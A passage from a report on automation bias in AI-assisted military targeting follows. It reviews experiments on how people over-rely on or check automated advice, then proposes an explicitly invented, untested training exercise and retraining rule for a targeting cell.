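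The effect of real consequences is harder to assess, because nobody in any of these studies could hurt anyone. Holbrook and colleagues showed participants pictures of children and of the aftermath of a drone strike, and told them that sparing an enemy would also lead to civilian deaths. The cadets had rules of engagement and imaginary colleagues to protect. Real stakes might make people check more carefully, but they might also make people lean on the software to share the blame, a tendency that Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues call moral buffering.

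Researchers can vary the money at stake in an experiment, though money is a poor substitute for lives. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), paying participants for accuracy made them more likely to override AI advice and improved their results when they had advice, but did much less to make them admit doubt. In one of the experiments, 35 per cent of answers were "I don't know" when participants had neither AI advice nor money at stake. With AI advice, the share was 1 per cent without money at stake and 7 per cent with it.

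Neither shooting experiment let participants ask for another look. A cadet who was unsure could let the clip run out, which counted as holding fire, and Holbrook's participants had to choose. A real analyst can ask for another pass by the drone, and often should. An AI-DSS could do harm by leading analysts to ask less often, even if they never accept a label they know is wrong.

### What carries over to trained operators

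The percentages from these experiments do not carry over to military operations. Holbrook and colleagues state that their task was not meant to resemble military procedure and that future studies need participants with relevant expertise. The Canberra cadets were closer to the job, but they made only 12 decisions in about 20 minutes and had no experience with the software. Some found the clips too slow to feel urgent. Neither these two studies nor the West Point study shows how people behave after months of using a system that is nearly always right.

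The experiments, like the Israeli one with a replica targeting system, suggest that operators will not necessarily follow a label just because it is on the screen. They also suggest that telling people the software can be wrong is not enough to protect them, since Holbrook's robot gave that warning itself.

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend adding AI-assisted scenarios to officer training so that future operators learn the limits of such systems. If instructors make half the labels in those scenarios wrong, trainees will probably learn to ignore the labels, as the cadets did. That habit would serve them badly if they later worked with a model that is right 95 times in 100. Instructors could instead plant errors at a realistic rate in most sessions and hold a separate session, announced in advance, that concentrates on the mistakes.

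A further, fairly inexpensive experiment could distinguish between the explanations. Researchers would give serving analysts and civilians the same drone images, with advice that is right nine times in ten. The image would stay on the screen for half of each group and disappear before the decision for the other half. If the analysts deferred as much as the civilians once the image was gone, armed forces would have good reason to fund access to the evidence for everyone who approves a target before spending more on courses about trust.

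## Experiments on training people to rely on automation correctly

West Point's cadets resisted wrong advice better than civilians did, but the academy's selection of cadets could explain the difference just as well as its training. To separate the two, researchers have to decide who gets the training, as they did in two early experiments. In one, a short lesson on automation bias cut commission errors (acting on wrong automated advice) by about a third. In the other, 80 per cent of trainees who had only been told that an alarm might fail overlooked its first failure, compared with 18 per cent of those who had practised with missed alarms. The lesson did not reduce missed failures, and the practice did not reduce commission errors. The participants were students tested in the same session as their training, so the results are weak evidence of what an analyst would remember six months later.

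### What a short lesson changed

The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied automation bias for NASA in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's final report on a series of these experiments, describes a simulated flight on a computer screen. Participants kept a marker on a moving target, watched gauges and pressed a button whenever they passed a point on a map. A computer aid announced events and told them how to respond, but it sometimes missed an event or gave a wrong instruction. Participants knew that the gauges and the map were always right.

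Skitka first compared 40 students who had the aid with 40 who did not. Out of six events that the aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average, and students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Students with the aid still did better overall, with 89 correct responses in 100 compared with 84 for those without it.

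These students thought, on average, that the aid announced 81 per cent of events, but it announced 94 per cent. They would have learned from a lecture on its true accuracy that it was better than they believed, which seems unlikely to make people check more.

In the next experiment, 144 students received one of three kinds of instruction and then worked alone or in pairs. All of them were told that the aid could be wrong.

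| Instruction | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.84 |
| You must check it | 3.31 |
| You must check it, and here are the two errors people tend to make | 2.59 |

Only the lesson on the two errors significantly reduced how often students followed wrong instructions. Students who had it still followed 43 per cent of them, even though the right answer was on the screen. The lesson did not reduce omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of 6 across all groups.

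Two other safeguards made no difference to either error. One was the word "Verify", which appeared beside every instruction from the aid for half of the participants. It probably failed because it was always there, and so didn't show which instructions to doubt. The other was a co-pilot, who had to solve multiplication problems as well as watch the screens, and so resembled a busy deputy more than a dedicated checker. Many approving officers also have other work to do, so a second signature on a target folder may add less protection than it seems to.

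Making people accountable has had mixed results. *Check the box!*, an experiment on hiring, cites earlier flight simulations in which responsibility for overall performance or accurate decisions reduced automation bias. In the hiring experiment, 93 participants chose candidates with an AI dashboard. Telling them that the AI could make mistakes significantly changed how thoroughly they checked, but emphasising their responsibility did not. The effect may depend on what people are accountable for. An analyst whose commander counts approved targets has a reason to hurry, even if often reminded that the decision is theirs.

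### Letting trainees see the system fail

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), by the Berlin researchers Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, reports an experiment that trained people through experience instead of a lecture. In it, 24 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid sounded an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students first learned to find and manage faults by hand in a four-hour session.

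On the second day, all the students heard that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, the aid worked perfectly for half of them and missed two of ten faults for the other half. The experimenter then told the second group which faults they had overlooked. Afterwards, both groups worked for 100 minutes, during which the aid handled nine faults correctly before missing the tenth.

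Among the participants who had only heard about failures, 80 per cent (about 8 of 10 people) overlooked that fault, compared with 18 per cent (about 2 of 11) of those who had experienced failures. The groups were very small, but the difference was statistically significant.

The aid missed another fault soon afterwards, and by then the groups were almost equal, at 22 and 18 per cent. The first group had apparently learned from one failure during the test what the others had learned in training. Learning this way in a targeting cell could get people killed. Operators might also never learn, because a launcher that nobody noticed may leave no trace in the cell's records, whereas a failing oxygen supply soon becomes obvious.

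The aid misdiagnosed the last fault, and about three-quarters of the students accepted the diagnosis, in nearly equal numbers from both groups. Practice with missed alarms had taught students to watch the system when the aid was silent but not to check the aid's diagnoses. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, trainees who experienced false diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely when no alarm was sounding.

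If targeting staff learn in the same way, a course with many examples of mislabelled trucks will not make them search the parts of the video that have no boxes. Likewise, the Army's rehearsals of the Patriot shootings would not have prepared crews for an aircraft that the radar never displayed.

Of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, about 80 per cent had not checked every relevant reading. The other 20 per cent had seen everything they needed to prove the aid wrong and followed it anyway. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* calls the first behaviour weak automation bias and the second strong. Requiring analysts to open the video addresses only the weak kind. An analyst who watches the video, sees a crane and still approves the label "launcher" needs practice in deciding what to do when the evidence and the software disagree.

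*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review that Manzey co-wrote, concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias in either novices or experts. That conclusion is consistent with these experiments if "prevent" means eliminate, since many trained participants still made mistakes. But training is useful, because a force that reviews thousands of nominations would gain a lot from cutting commission errors by a third.

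Showing trainees a system's failures can make them underestimate it. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, describe an experiment with 116 people in which those who saw the system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. The Australian cadets who stopped trusting their labels after the first mistake reacted similarly. A course therefore has to include enough correct output for trainees to learn when to accept it.

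### What makes checking harder

In *Automation bias* (2011), Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed research from several fields, focusing on healthcare. Most studies found that decision aids improved performance overall, but the aids also introduced new errors that people often failed to recognise. According to Romeo and Conti's summary of the review, heavy workloads, complex tasks and time pressure made people rely on automation more, while experience and confidence in their own decisions made them rely on it less.

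Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, questioned the common view that automation bias arises mainly when people do several tasks at once. They also found it in people doing a single task, usually a diagnosis in which the aid's answer was hard to check. They suggested reducing the mental effort that decisions require. Few of the studies they reviewed tested whether errors were significantly more common than in a control group, which is a reason for caution about the whole field.

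*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports a later experiment in which 120 participants prescribed medicines with computer alerts that were sometimes wrong. Depending on the condition, participants made between 52 and 66 per cent of the possible commission errors. Harder cases and interruptions made no difference. The hard cases may not have been hard enough to show an effect, but commanders shouldn't assume that reducing interruptions will prevent these errors.

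Even a few correct suggestions may make people trust an aid too much. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 27 radiologists who rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent among the least experienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced.

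Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies of AI advice with nearly 20,000 participants. They found that professional experience offered the best protection and that active checking helped, while explanations often increased trust in wrong advice. Not all the studies found that people defer to machines. In one, 124 police officers judged incident scenarios and tended to accept the advice that matched their own view. Officers who do this need to practise questioning recommendations that seem obviously right.

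Few of the 35 studies tested training. In one, 40 university students evaluated loan applications, and those who were given information about lending relied less on wrong predictions. The equivalent for imagery analysts would be more time learning what launchers look like. In another, 160 students managed simulated uncrewed vehicles, and feedback meant to calibrate their trust did not help them recognise wrong recommendations. Showing analysts which target they got wrong may be more useful than telling them that they trust a system too much.

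### Changing the screen or the procedure

An armed force can also change how people receive the advice. Designs that use "cognitive forcing" interrupt quick acceptance, for instance by making people answer before seeing the advice, wait for it, or request it. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment with 199 people that included all three designs, in which forcing reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did. Participants liked the forcing designs less because they were more work. A unit that chooses its display by user preference may therefore pick a less effective one.

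Forcing measures do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment on judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three such measures failed to reduce bias among 373 participants, especially those who do not enjoy demanding thought. It also cites five studies, with a total of 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. By that standard, explanations are useful if they link an analyst directly to the right three seconds of video, but not if they refer the analyst to six databases.

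Richer displays can also raise people's scores without improving their judgement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice from an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. Their score was how often they accepted right advice or overrode wrong advice, so someone who accepted everything would have scored 75 per cent. Scores rose from 61.8 per cent with the plainest display to 66.9 per cent with the richest. But the richer displays only made people accept more advice, and did not make them better at telling right advice from wrong.

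A fairer measure is the share of wrong advice that people override minus the share of right advice that they override. Across all the displays, participants overrode about 39 per cent of the wrong advice and 28 per cent of the right advice, a difference of 11 percentage points. A person who accepts all advice or rejects all advice scores 0. The measure fits the definition in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

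Pokorny's recent dissertation on military cyber-intelligence work contains the most relevant test of a procedure for intelligence staff. The experiment compared adversarial questioning, alternative scenarios and aids for reasoning about probability with a control condition. Its 156 participants worked on signals intelligence, imagery or public sources, with clear or ambiguous material.

Adversarial questioning worked best, raising decision accuracy by 13 percentage points over the control, and it helped most when the material was ambiguous. The effect was 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large for a measure of this kind, compared with about 0.75 for Skitka's lesson on automation bias. The dissertation is on Zenodo, a repository that does not peer-review its deposits. The effect is also for overall accuracy, so it does not distinguish accepting wrong recommendations from rejecting right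 ones. Before making adversarial questioning compulsory, an armed force should repeat the experiment with its own analysts and count the two kinds of error separately.

The dissertation also describes 50 exercises in which one team tried to deceive another. Analysts alone detected 46 per cent of attacks, the AI alone 39 per cent, and both together 71 per cent. If their misses were unrelated, the combined rate would be about 67 per cent. The gain from combining them would shrink if analysts started looking only where the AI had raised an alarm.

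None of these experiments tested whether requiring a written reason for each approval reduces errors. Writing "launcher, visible at 14:06 in today's video" would at least force an analyst to find the evidence. After 200 nominations, though, the analyst may just paste in the same sentence. A supervisor could check a sample of the reasons against the video, which would also make analysts accountable for accuracy rather than speed.

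Operators do not have to remember a procedure if the screen enforces it, but training still works in situations the screen's designers did not foresee. An armed force will probably need both, because requiring analysts to make a first judgement is of little use if they cannot recognise a launcher.

### How long training lasts, and what an update does to it

The experiments with assigned training provide little evidence about when to repeat it. In the Berlin study, the group that had practised with missed alarms kept checking more often through nine faults in a row that the aid handled correctly, which shows that the effect lasted for part of an afternoon. The West Point and Canberra experiments each tested cadets only once, so they do not measure forgetting either. The clinical study of tumour detection without AI concerned the loss of an unaided skill after three months, but an analyst might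 keep that skill and still lose the habit of using it.

These experiments do not show whether refresher training should be monthly, quarterly or yearly, so the choice is a judgement about cost and risk. A unit could start with a guess and adjust the interval as results come in.

In an experiment that Romeo and Conti describe, 45 participants worked on reconnaissance photographs with what they believed was an AI. People tended to transfer the trust they had learned with one AI to later systems, although they do not usually assume that one colleague is as reliable as another. An analyst who has used a good model for a year may therefore trust its replacement before there is evidence that it is reliable. The experiment did not test updates to a single system, where the familiar name and screen might make the transfer even stronger.

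In a 2019 paper cited in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues described a trade-off between an update's performance and its compatibility. An update is compatible if the new version still gets right what the old version got right, so that users can keep relying on it in the same cases.

An update can be more accurate but less compatible. The replacement language model in the earlier Maven example made fewer mistakes, but most of them were unfamiliar. An accuracy score does not show this, so engineers should also report how many cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

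### A worked exercise for a targeting cell

Military writers have begun to propose training of this kind. *Bias Vs. Bots*, for example, describes a course for officers built around a fictional scenario, Operation Broken Signal, in which they must lead while their information is disrupted and distorted. The exercise below is an example based on the findings above. Nobody has tested it, and all its numbers are invented.

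A cell of six analysts, an approving officer and a lawyer uses Larch, the fictional targeting system from the lifecycle plan. The exercise begins with an hour of announced practice. The instructor explains commission and omission errors, and everyone writes down which checks they think Larch makes. Each person then works through one example of every failure in the table and learns immediately what they missed. They also see cases where Larch is right but a hasty analyst would doubt it.

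The scored session takes a little over four and a half hours. The six analysts review 240 nominations, 40 each, at six minutes per nomination, and lose 40 minutes to a system outage. One in ten nominations is wrong, twice Larch's usual rate, so that there are enough mistakes to score without teaching people to reject everything.

| What the cell meets | Number | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Correct nomination | 216 | Approve it |
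| Crane or farm sprayer labelled as a launcher | 12 | Reject it |
| Correct label on a building, but the record is out of date and the site is now a clinic | 12 | Stop it and ask for a new image |
| Launcher in the video that Larch does not mark | 12 | Report it |
| One video feed stops, and Larch shows no warning | Once, for 20 minutes | Notice the gap and search that area by other means |
| Larch goes down completely | Once, for 40 minutes | Work by hand from a priority list agreed in advance |

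The training includes the unmarked launchers and the silent feed because practice with wrong labels alone would probably not reduce omission errors. The outdated records are a separate category because Larch's label can be correct while the target is unlawful. During the complete outage, the instructor records how many launchers the analysts find unaided, which shows whether they could still dispute a label.

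The approving officer and the lawyer see the current image and make their own judgement before they learn what the analyst decided. In Skitka's study, pairs who shared one screen did no better than people working alone, so a second reviewer should at least start from the evidence rather than from the analyst's decision. Anyone may hold a nomination and ask for another look. If the nomination is wrong, the hold counts as a caught error. If the nomination is right, the instructor records the delay separately.

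Suppose the cell takes the test in January and again in March, after a model update.

| Result | January | March |
|---|---|---|
| Correct nominations rejected | 11 of 216 | 11 of 216 |
| Wrong labels caught | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Outdated records caught | 8 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Unmarked launchers found | 9 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Wrong nominations caught, minus correct ones rejected | 75% − 5% = 70 points | 58% − 5% = 53 points |

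The combined score fell by 17 points, but the separate rows are more useful because they show that wrong labels were the only errors the cell missed more often. The cell needs to be shown what the new model gets wrong, not given another lesson on outdated records.

With only 12 wrong labels, a drop from 10 to 6 would happen by chance about one time in ten even if the analysts were as good as before. The retraining rule should allow for this:

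- Before anyone uses a new model or data source on real targets, the cell reviews a short batch with planted errors.
- If it catches fewer than 8 of 12 in any category, it reviews a second batch of that category within a week. Until then, it keeps using the old version.
- If the second result is also below two-thirds, the cell practises that kind of error and takes the test again.
- If it rejects more than 10 per cent of correct nominations, the next practice session concentrates on cases in which Larch was right.
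- A new theatre or mission triggers the whole exercise, whatever the last score was.

The commander chooses the thresholds. A commander hunting launchers in an empty desert might tolerate more misses than one working over a city, and should write down the reason before seeing the scores.

A headquarters with 40 analysts could use the exercise to find its own refresher interval. It would train everyone, then test 20 analysts chosen at random after three months and the other 20 after six. With 20 planted errors for each analyst, chance alone would be unlikely to produce a difference of more than about 6 percentage points between the two groups' catch rates. If the six-month group did clearly worse, the headquarters would have a reason to pay for the shorter interval. Both groups would need to use the same version of Larch throughout, which may be the hardest condition to meet.
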